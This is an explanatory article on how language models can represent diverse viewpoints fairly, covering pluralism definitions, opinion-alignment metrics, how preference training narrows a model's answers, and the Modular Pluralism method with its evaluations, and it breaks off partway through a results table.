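# How language models can represent diverse communities and viewpoints fairly: community modules, consensus statements and their evaluation

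## What it means for generated text to represent several viewpoints

Pluralistic alignment is artificial intelligence research on making language models represent people who disagree with one another. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these programs contested moral and political questions, and researchers use them to condense the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people into a few paragraphs. In both cases, one text has to represent many people, and it can do so fairly in more than one sense.

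In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine three positions on whether a city should expand its car-free streets: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access for cars. A fair chatbot might set out all three. If a resident asks for an answer that puts people with limited mobility first, it might reason from that priority and stick to it. It might also match the distribution of public opinion. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the chatbot would give those answers in about those shares over many conversations.

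A viewpoint here is a distinct position on a contested question that an identifiable set of people hold. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) named three aims for representing several viewpoints. Under Overton pluralism, one answer presents the whole range of reasonable viewpoints. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a particular viewpoint, value or group perspective on request. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as a stated population does.

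### What each aim asks of a model

The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapt it to question answering. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer meets their lower standard of being reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may exclude some answers on further grounds, such as safety. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if it outputs the whole set, either as separate answers or as one response that combines them.

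Because of the "or" in that definition, a belief with little evidence still counts as reasonable if enough people hold it, and the definition does not specify how many are enough. One method that Sorensen and colleagues propose is to survey a population, group similar answers and keep those above a minimum level of support. A 25% minimum would exclude from the car-free answer the view of the one resident in five who wants to keep current access for cars, while a 1% minimum might let in some very odd proposals. They acknowledge that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, where a marginal position appears to have the same standing as a well-supported one, and they suggest stating how much support each answer has. Current models are some way from covering even a carefully built window. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores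 of 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1.

For steerable pluralism, the request can name a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value, and the response has to follow from it. A model that answers differently when a user asks for the view of elderly residents may have produced only a stereotype of them, so a change in the output doesn't show that the steering worked. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model's answers with survey responses from the named group, with and without the instruction, and count the steering as faithful only if the instruction shrinks the gap. A value such as "put access for people with limited mobility first" has no survey responses of its own, so a tester has to judge whether the answer follows from the value. A request for this value can also require a different answer from a request for the views of people with limited mobility, who may themselves disagree about car-free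 streets. Some would gain safer pavements, while others depend on being driven to the door.

Distributional pluralism is a property of many answers taken together. A resident who asks once sees only one position, so distributional pluralism is poorly suited to advice. It suits work in which the model stands in for a population, such as testing a survey before paying respondents. Because the model gives each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it, its answers also include common but harmful opinions. Sorensen and colleagues would limit this problem by restricting the answers to reasonable ones.

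Sorensen and colleagues also warned that a single model may be unable to satisfy Overton and distributional pluralism at once. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found an example in Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They put short controversial questions to the raw model and to its chat version, drew five answers to each question, and sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The raw model mostly picked a side, but which side varied between answers. The chat version presented both sides much more often, so single answers became broader, but its answers varied much less. The study did not compare the answers with a survey of people, so it shows that variety fell but not whether the answers became a worse match for any real public.

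More recent models show a similar split in medicine. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined clinical cases in which values conflict. It found that the models' explanations covered values on both sides, with an average coverage score of 0.86, but their final recommendations were highly consistent. Patients with the same dilemma would therefore read about both options but mostly get the same advice.

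### Whose opinions count

Each of these aims requires a reference population, meaning the people whose views are the standard for judging whether a model has represented opinion correctly. "Significant swaths of the population" could refer to the city's residents, everyone who works there or the whole country, and the window of reasonable answers may differ for each. Wu and Bodhwani sort reference populations into undivided populations, countries or regions, and subgroups defined by attributes such as age or religion. One survey can supply several reference populations, and a model can match the average over all respondents without matching the average over respondents above 70.

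Wu and Bodhwani use an invented example to show how badly this can fail. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. The model assigns 20% to the first group and 80% to the second.

| | People who say yes | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

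The error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all possible answers. For group A, the error is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. For the two groups together, it is zero because the overestimate in one exactly cancels the underestimate in the other. If group A were people without cars and group B were drivers, a council that checked the model only against the city-wide result would find no error, but it would get the opinions of non-drivers whenever it asked about drivers.

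Testing smaller groups exposes such errors, but the results are less certain. Splitting a survey of 1,000 people by sex, five age bands and four religions leaves an average of 25 people in each group. With so few respondents, an opinion that half of a group holds could easily come out at 35% or 65%, so a model's apparent error for a small group may be mostly noise in the survey. Overton pluralism has been tested least on smaller groups. Wu and Bodhwani found four eligible studies of it up to October 2026, all of which treated the population as a single group, so there is little evidence on whether models cover the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

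Someone also has to choose the question and its possible answers. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that a system can produce varied outputs and still rest on categories that the affected people had no power to change. A street can be a place of commerce, memory, refuge or surveillance to different people, and a choice among three levels of car access leaves most of that out. His evidence includes a project on generating images of public spaces, in which participants proposed 634 concepts and workshops reduced them to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Majority voting then turned people's judgments into pairs of better and worse images for training. Many comparisons came out neutral, which could mean a balanced trade-off, real disagreement or a picture that showed too little, and the pairs could not record any of these. People still preferred the trained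 model's images to the original model's more often than not, so Mushkani's argument is more about who has authority over the categories than about the quality of the output.

### How developers train models and test their answers

Most methods for representing viewpoints intervene at some stage of a model's training. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to better predict the next word. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on AI systems that help groups find common ground, describes a pretrained model as a next-word prediction machine. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this training gives the model some tendency towards distributional pluralism, because the best prediction reproduces the proportions in which writers on the internet answer a question. Those proportions reflect the people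 who wrote the text, who may be very different from a city's electorate.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, selected set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. They can also use it to make a model write like a particular community by training it on that community's newspapers or online discussions.

In preference training, people rate or compare the model's texts, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the main model to write text that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Minority opinions can get lost at this stage. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer in favour of car-free streets and 40% prefer one against. A reward model with a single score for everybody ranks the favourable answer higher, so training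 pushes the main model towards it every time. A reward model can instead predict how a particular person would judge a text. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* by giving the reward model each person's written opinion along with the text.

To test distributional pluralism, researchers need a number for how far a model's shares of answers lie from the public's. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It takes the average $M$ of the two sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$, measures how far each departs from that average, and combines the results:

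$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, as here, the Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no answer in common. Suppose the city splits 50/30/20 on car-free streets and a model always recommends broad expansion. The average of the two distributions is 75/15/10, and the distance is about 0.56. Without the square root, the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here 0.31, so readers need to know which of the two a study reports. A distance can also be small when the model leaves out an opinion entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers in shares of 70, 20 and 10%, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that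 10% of people chose.

Open-ended text needs other tools, because the tester must first work out which viewpoints it contains. A natural-language-inference model takes two texts and predicts whether one implies the other. For example, it should predict that "the council should close more streets but let disabled drivers through" implies "car-free streets should have exemptions". *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which pairs a general model with smaller models for particular communities, uses an inference model to measure what percentage of the values on a prepared list an answer reflects. The result depends on which values are listed and how they are worded. An answer that reports residents' wish to keep their cars without endorsing it implies "some residents want to keep their cars" but not "residents should keep their cars".

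A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of people. Researchers use model judges widely because they are cheap and can apply almost any criterion that fits into an instruction. In the Llama 2 study, for example, GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "both". Lake and colleagues note that such judges have known biases, such as not using the whole rating scale, but argue that these matter less when the same judge compares similar systems. This argument is weaker for viewpoints, because a judge with little information about a position may fail to recognise it in any system's answer. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to check judges' assessments against people's, especially on unfamiliar perspectives.

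### Consensus statements, summaries and ranges of views

When a model works from what a particular group has written, the kind of document it writes matters as much as the model's accuracy. Suppose a city receives several hundred letters about car-free streets. A summary reports what the letters contain, including how opinion divides. A range of views sets out each reasonable position, and may include one that no letter mentioned. A consensus statement is a short text written to be as acceptable as possible to all members of the group. Bakker and colleagues distinguish it from a summary because it is judged by whether the people who gave their opinions agree with it, rather than by its accuracy about the source material.

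One of their examples, picked at random from the divisive questions, shows how a consensus statement can leave out a disagreement. Three people gave opinions on whether Britain should lower its speed limits. The first said yes, citing pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The second would keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, and enforce them better. The third thought the limits mostly fine. The model's statement described current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel efficiency and pollution. It mentions the first person's concerns about pollution and fuel use only as topics for education, and it omits both that person's demand to lower the limits and the second person's wish to reduce some of them. The statement would be a bad summary of the three opinions,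 but it might do well as a consensus statement, since all three people could probably accept stricter enforcement near schools.

Some tests measure how well a text covers people's opinions, and others measure whether people approve of it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries cover each person's opinion and found lower scores for minority opinions in every model tested. That measure would penalise the speed-limit statement for the omission that may have made agreement possible. Approval ratings can miss such omissions, because a group can approve of a text that says little about what divides it. These omissions become dangerous when officials read a consensus statement as a record of public opinion. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for techniques that represent diverse perspectives without collapsing them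 into false consensus.

A divided population can also be represented by more than one statement. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, contrasts single consensus statements with two alternatives. The first is Pol.is, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and maps where they disagree. The second is a slate, which other researchers use: a small set of statements selected to represent the population in proportion to its opinions. On a slate of five, the 20% of residents who want to keep current access for cars would be entitled to one statement.

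## How language models leave viewpoints out

A language model can lose a viewpoint at several stages. The viewpoint may be rare in the training text, raters may have favoured other views during preference training, or the model may give it a reasonable probability but still rarely produce it. Researchers first measured these omissions on a large scale in 2023, by asking models multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls.

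### Skewed text and skewed raters

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in the Pew Research Center's US polls. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

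Their score takes account of the order of the answers. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always answers "not at all". For each question, the score uses the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is the least distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With $N$ possible answers, the largest possible distance is $N-1$, and the score is

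$$1-\frac{W(D_{\text{model}},D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}$$

averaged over all questions. In the example, the two models score 2/3 and 0.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall US population than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the population as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models with only pretraining came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, which may reflect who writes on the internet. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthier people. For example, davinci, a pretrained model, scored 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, scoring 0.692 and 0.708, and the drop was larger for the lower-income group.

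The raters are a plausible cause. OpenAI described the raters for an earlier model as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. People over 65 were among the groups that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have used different raters for the models in their study.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys, and they scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model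 gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it. The model's answers moved closer to those of people in a particular country when it was asked how someone from there would answer, though the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect.

Most of this model's pretraining text was in English, and most of its raters were North American. Durmus and colleagues also varied how much the model was trained on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled. For this model, the pretraining text is therefore a likelier cause of that resemblance than the raters, although the study did not compare different training texts.

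### How a 70% preference becomes a 100% answer

Preference training can remove a viewpoint even if the raters are a perfect sample of the public. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer in favour of car-free streets and 30% prefer one against. The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, $r_1$ and $r_2$, into the chance that a rater picks the first:

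$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

For this chance to equal 0.7, $r_1$ must exceed $r_2$ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Only the difference matters, so let the scores be 0.85 and 0. These scores still reflect the 70/30 split, but the minority's answer disappears when the main model is trained to maximise its average score. If the model gives the favourable answer with probability $p$, its average score is $0.85p$, which is highest at $p=1$, so the best-scoring model gives the majority's answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result and points out that a split of 51 to 49 is enough for this to happen.

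Developers normally limit this effect by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before preference training, called the reference model. The penalty is a constant, $\beta$, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that grade reasoning steps, derives the best policy under such a penalty:

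$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the car-free example, training multiplies the odds of the favourable answer by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$, so the final odds depend on the model's starting odds and the strength of the penalty, $\beta$.

| Shares before training (for / against) | Penalty | Shares after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | none | 100 / 0 |
| 50 / 50 | β = 1 | 70 / 30 |
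| 70 / 30 | β = 1 | 84.5 / 15.5 |
| 90 / 10 | β = 1 | 95.5 / 4.5 |
| 70 / 30 | β = 0.1 | 99.99 / 0.01 |

A model that starts at 70/30 already matches the public. Even with raters who split the same way and an exactly correct reward model, training with β = 1 halves the minority's share, because it counts the majority's preference twice, once through the text and again through the raters. A model that starts at 90/10 stays skewed, so preference training from representative raters doesn't correct for unrepresentative text. The penalty keeps the probability of every answer the reference model could give above zero, but a probability of 0.01% means an answer appears in about one conversation in ten thousand. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the aim of maximising average reward, which the penalty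 opposes but doesn't remove.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which in the example gives exactly 70/30 from any starting point. When they trained two small models this way, the divergence between the models' answers and the reward model's preferences fell by 29% and 41%. The method can only be as fair as the reward model, and real reward models are less accurate than the one in the example. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models predicted people's ratings of an answer less well when raters disagreed about it.

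### Repeating the most probable answer

A model that assigns the minority's answer a 30% probability may still rarely or never give that answer. Language models usually draw each next word at random from the probabilities they compute, adjusted by a setting called temperature ($T$). The adjustment raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the answer depends on a single word, such as yes or no, a 70/30 split stays 70/30 at a temperature of 1 and becomes about 94/6 at 0.3. Near zero, the model gives the majority's answer almost every time.

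Even at a temperature of 1, answers to open-ended requests don't vary much. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

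Two answers to the same request can have a similarity of 0.8 and still express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study compared its scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, score about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Even so, pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. In a new test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same request, it is unclear whether the models do so more often than people.

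Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide that human comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 requests in 13 languages that several volunteers had each answered, and drew 50 answers to each from 23 open models. Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. The narrowing does seem real, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

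### Lost diversity or one longer answer?

The 70/30 example allowed only one-sided answers, but a model can also cover both sides in one answer, which raters may prefer to either. Lake and colleagues argue on this basis that preference training mostly gathers diverse content into single answers. In their Llama 2 comparison, chat training made answers to controversial questions less varied but more than ten times as long. To see what was missing, they had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered each answer from the raw model, and how helpful the raw answer was. The raw answers with the most missing content were mostly unhelpful. They concluded that most of the apparent loss comes from dropping irrelevant material and merging several answers into one.

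In Lake and colleagues' own results, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and even more alike, so a model can give similar answers repeatedly without writing long ones that combine several views. Their method also can't detect viewpoints that the raw model never produced, and they acknowledge that such gaps are a crucial source of underrepresentation.

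If the argument always held, models should do about as well as people when each text has room for only one idea, or when the task asks for a list of different ideas. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) tested both situations. They collected human responses to a task and counted how many had at least one model response close by in embedding space. Suppose four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing covers three of the four. As a realistic benchmark, they also measured how well an equally large second sample of people covered the first.

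| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1 | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Ten unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

The stories by models and people were all 200 to 250 words long, so models could not make up the difference by writing more. The instructions for the rope task called for lists of distinct uses, so one response could include several ideas, but the models still covered far less than people did. The shortfall was greatest for unusual human responses. Fan fiction that the models missed was more likely to contain sentence fragments and characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

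These results limit Lake and colleagues' argument but don't refute it for contested questions. Yang and colleagues tested five modest-sized open models, all after instruction training, so they can't tell which stage of training caused the gap. Their tasks involve creativity rather than opinion, and the human stories were excerpts from a fan site, not responses to the instructions given to the models. In another check on length, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to its first 500 characters. This barely changed the gap between models and people, so long answers aren't inflating the similarity scores. But the cut also removes anything that appears later in an answer, so the check doesn't show that long answers leave views out.

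The most direct test compares models from the same family before and after each training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, an open family whose developers released intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the remaining variety as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

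| Version of Olmo 3 | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | – | – | 93% |

Preference training reduced variety in the Instruct version, but it isn't the only cause of lost variety. The Think version had already lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on examples written by just two other models. The 70/30 calculation also shouldn't be read as a forecast, since RL-Zero kept 93% of the original variety even though its training had no KL penalty. This is probably because its rewards mostly depended on whether an answer was correct, so many different answers could earn the same score. RL-Zero was also much less accurate than the other two versions.

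Karouzos and colleagues then asked how much of the loss of variety came from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the share of the loss that remained when they counted only correct answers ranged from under 10% for one set of programming problems to 83% for a test of following instructions. They conclude that Lake and colleagues and their critics are both right, depending on the task. Contested questions have no answer key, so researchers cannot divide the loss this way. The Think version lost the most variety on these questions, with a 78% drop on PRISM, which the study used to test for a single perspective on contested topics. Its answers to the same prompt still contradicted one another, which could mean that it retained several positions or that it was incoherent. The Instruct version's answers contradicted one another less, which suggests that its positions, as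 well as its wording, had become more uniform.

The argument about longer answers is therefore strongest for yes-or-no controversies, where one answer can easily present both sides. It is weaker for questions with many positions, and it doesn't apply when the user needs a single recommendation or story.

### Harms claimed and harms measured

The most serious claim is that training erases minority viewpoints. Xiao and colleagues warn that models may completely disregard minority opinions, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference training, cites their work for the claim that groups underrepresented in the preference data suffer most. But the experiments by Xiao and colleagues compared models with a reward model, not with groups of people. Santurkar and colleagues came closer to measuring erasure by comparing models with opinion polls. They found that text-davinci-003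 typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, even where Americans were divided. That was an early model answering multiple-choice questions, and they left open whether the pattern carries over to conversation. Measuring how varied a model's answers are can't show whether it has lost viewpoints, because the answers can become more alike while keeping the positions that matter, or stay varied while losing one. Summarisation provides more direct evidence of loss, since models cover minority opinions less well.

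Some papers also claim wider damage to public debate. Durmus and colleagues mention the risk that models homogenise people's beliefs, and Jiang and colleagues mention the risk that they homogenise human thought over the long term. Yang and colleagues review experiments in which people who used ChatGPT to brainstorm came up with more similar ideas, and argumentative essays written with the help of an earlier OpenAI model were less diverse. These experiments measured the texts, but not what the writers believed afterwards or how public debate changed.

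The claim that many systems give the same answer is the best supported, because Davey and colleagues compared the systems with people. Using several models helps a little, because answers from different models are less alike than repeated answers from one. When Yang and colleagues pooled the outputs of several models, each additional model covered fewer new human responses, and the pool still covered less than a single human sample. Rewording the request is another easy remedy. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

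## Adding community models to a general model

Pooling several general models adds little variety because their answers are so alike. A developer can instead add models that are deliberately different. *Modular Pluralism* introduced a method that uses community models, which are small language models each trained on the texts of one community. Each community model comments on a question before a larger, general model answers it. The comments are meant to supply viewpoints that the general model would leave out.

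The general model doesn't change, so the method works with proprietary systems such as ChatGPT, which outsiders can query but not retrain. If developers discover that a system neglects some community, they can address this by training one more small model and leaving the rest alone. *Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar arrangement for facts, in which small models trained on particular domains wrote background information for a general one.

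### Six communities from news and Reddit

The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters that already follows instructions. Each copy was trained on a different collection of text: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news, or posts from the discussion site Reddit in one of the same three categories. To save computing power, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

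Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compiled the collections for *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, a study of how partisan text affects a model's politics. They sorted news articles by the political ratings of the website AllSides, took Reddit posts from lists of left- and right-leaning forums, and removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. Their "centre" Reddit collection comes from forums that aren't about politics, so a community model trained on it represents people talking about other things rather than political moderates.

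It is unclear how much the six models differ. When Feng, Park and colleagues trained two older models on the same collections, the models' political leanings generally moved in the expected direction, but most of the shifts were small. The training in *Modular Pluralism* was light, with one pass through each collection and a low learning rate, which limits how much each step changes the parameters. The paper prints all six models' comments on whether to take down 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for offensive content. Two of the comments weigh both sides, much as a general chatbot would, though one of these adds the less obvious argument that closing the forum would push its users into more hidden places.

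### Three ways to use the comments

Given a question $q$, each of the $k$ community models $c_i$ generates a comment $m_i=c_i(q)$. The general model uses these comments differently depending on which kind of pluralism the developer wants.

For Overton pluralism, it receives the question and all the comments together, with an instruction to comment on the situation with the help of these passages:

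$$\text{response}=\mathrm{LLM}(q\mid m_1,\dots,m_k)$$

The general model then summarises six short documents, and it may add points of its own. In the 4chan example, its answer covered free speech, the rights of private platforms and the argument about more hidden places.

For steerable pluralism, the user names an attribute $a$, such as a political party or a value. The general model compares the comments, selects the one that best reflects the attribute, and answers with only that comment in view:

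$$m^*=\mathrm{select}(m_1,\dots,m_k\mid \mathrm{LLM},q,a),\qquad \text{response}=\mathrm{LLM}(q\mid m^*,a)$$

The general model's selection can only be as good as the comments it has to choose from. If a council wanted the views of elderly residents on car-free streets, the general model would have to choose among six comments from models trained on partisan news and Reddit, none of which was trained to represent elderly people.

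For distributional pluralism, the general model answers the question once for each comment. Each time, the system records $d_i$, the probabilities that the general model gives to the possible answers after reading comment $m_i$. It then takes a weighted average:

$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,d_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1$$

Each weight $w_i$ is community $i$'s share of the population. Suppose a city has three communities: half of the residents have no car, 30% drive by choice and 20% can't get around without a car. The invented figures below show what the general model might answer after reading each community's comment.

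| Comment from | Weight | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents without cars | 0.5 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Residents who drive by choice | 0.3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Residents who need a car | 0.2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| **Weighted average** | | **48%** | **32.5%** | **19.5%** |
| Average with equal weights | | 36.7% | 41.7% | 21.7% |

Broad expansion gets 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 48%. The weighted result is close to the 50/30/20 split in the earlier example of this city. With equal weights, exemptions become the most popular answer, because the smallest community counts as much as the largest.

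The experiments in *Modular Pluralism* used equal weights by default, so they provide little evidence about how well population shares would work. The weights also can't correct the distributions they multiply. Each $d_i$ is the general model's response to one comment, not a survey of the community. If the comments didn't affect the general model's answers, all the $d_i$ would be identical and changing the weights would have no effect.

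The method doesn't need access to the general model's parameters, but averaging requires its answer probabilities, which companies don't always disclose. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, found that the interfaces for GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude models didn't provide them. They instead drew several answers to each question and counted how often each one occurred, which works but requires several times as many queries.

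### Six tests and their answer keys

The researchers tested each of the three uses in two ways.

| Aim | Material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Value Kaleidoscope | Share of listed values that the answer expresses |
| Overton | Pairs of answers | How often people or GPT-4 find one answer more pluralistic |
| Steerable | Value Kaleidoscope | Accuracy in judging whether a given value supports or opposes an action |
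| Steerable | OpinionQA | Accuracy in predicting a US group's most common survey answer |
| Distributional | MoralChoice | Distance from a target distribution |
| Distributional | GlobalOpinionQA | Distance from a country's survey answers |

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA are the survey datasets researchers had used to show whose opinions models reflect. The other two rely much more on language models for their answer keys.

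Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, collected 31,000 short descriptions of situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, that people had typed into an online demonstration of an earlier system. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, about seven per situation and 218,000 in all. It also explained each one and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it, or either, depending on the context. For example, honesty counts against the lie, while the friend's well-being counts in favour of it.

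Three crowdworkers checked each entry in a tenth of the dataset. All three approved 91% of the entries and 87% of the labels. They suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because they seemed to find it hard to think of additions. A further 613 annotators, recruited to include marginalised groups, showed no statistically significant differences between groups in whether they agreed with the values. The lists are therefore reasonable, but they still come from GPT-4. An answer could also mention every value on the list and leave out what a particular community wants, because a value such as honesty isn't a viewpoint.

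Scherrer and colleagues' MoralChoice dataset has 687 scenarios with a clear answer and 680 ambiguous ones. In one clear scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate into them. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, and annotators confirmed that one action was preferable. The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand and used an OpenAI model to generate more like them.

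*Modular Pluralism* sets a target of 100/0 for clear scenarios and 50/50 for ambiguous ones. The 50/50 target is a convention rather than a poll result, and a real public might well split 70/30 on assisted dying. The test therefore shows whether a model is unsure when it should be, but not whether it matches the spread of views in a population.

The researchers compared the method with three baselines. The plain model received only the question. For the prompting baseline, the researchers added a sentence instructing the model to reflect diverse values and perspectives in its response. In the routing baseline, the general model chose the most suitable community based on a description of each, then answered using that community's comment. Routing resembles the selection step in steerable pluralism, except that the general model chooses before it receives any comments.

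In the OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and Value Kaleidoscope steering tests, only prompting and Modular Pluralism gave the model an extra line. In OpinionQA, the line told the model which group it belonged to. In GlobalOpinionQA, it gave the country, and in the Value Kaleidoscope test, it instructed the model to comment on the situation with respect to the value. Prompting is therefore the fairer baseline in all three, because part of any lead Modular Pluralism has over the plain model or routing may come from the extra line.

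### Gains over prompting

The six general models were three sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), in both raw and chat versions. They date from 2023 and 2024, so their absolute scores don't indicate what current models can do. The table shows ChatGPT's results on the four tests for which *Modular Pluralism* gives comparable scores.

| Test | Plain | Prompting | Routing | Modular Pluralism |
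|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed values covered | 19.3% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 29.0% |
| Steering to a value, three labels | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Steering to a US group | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
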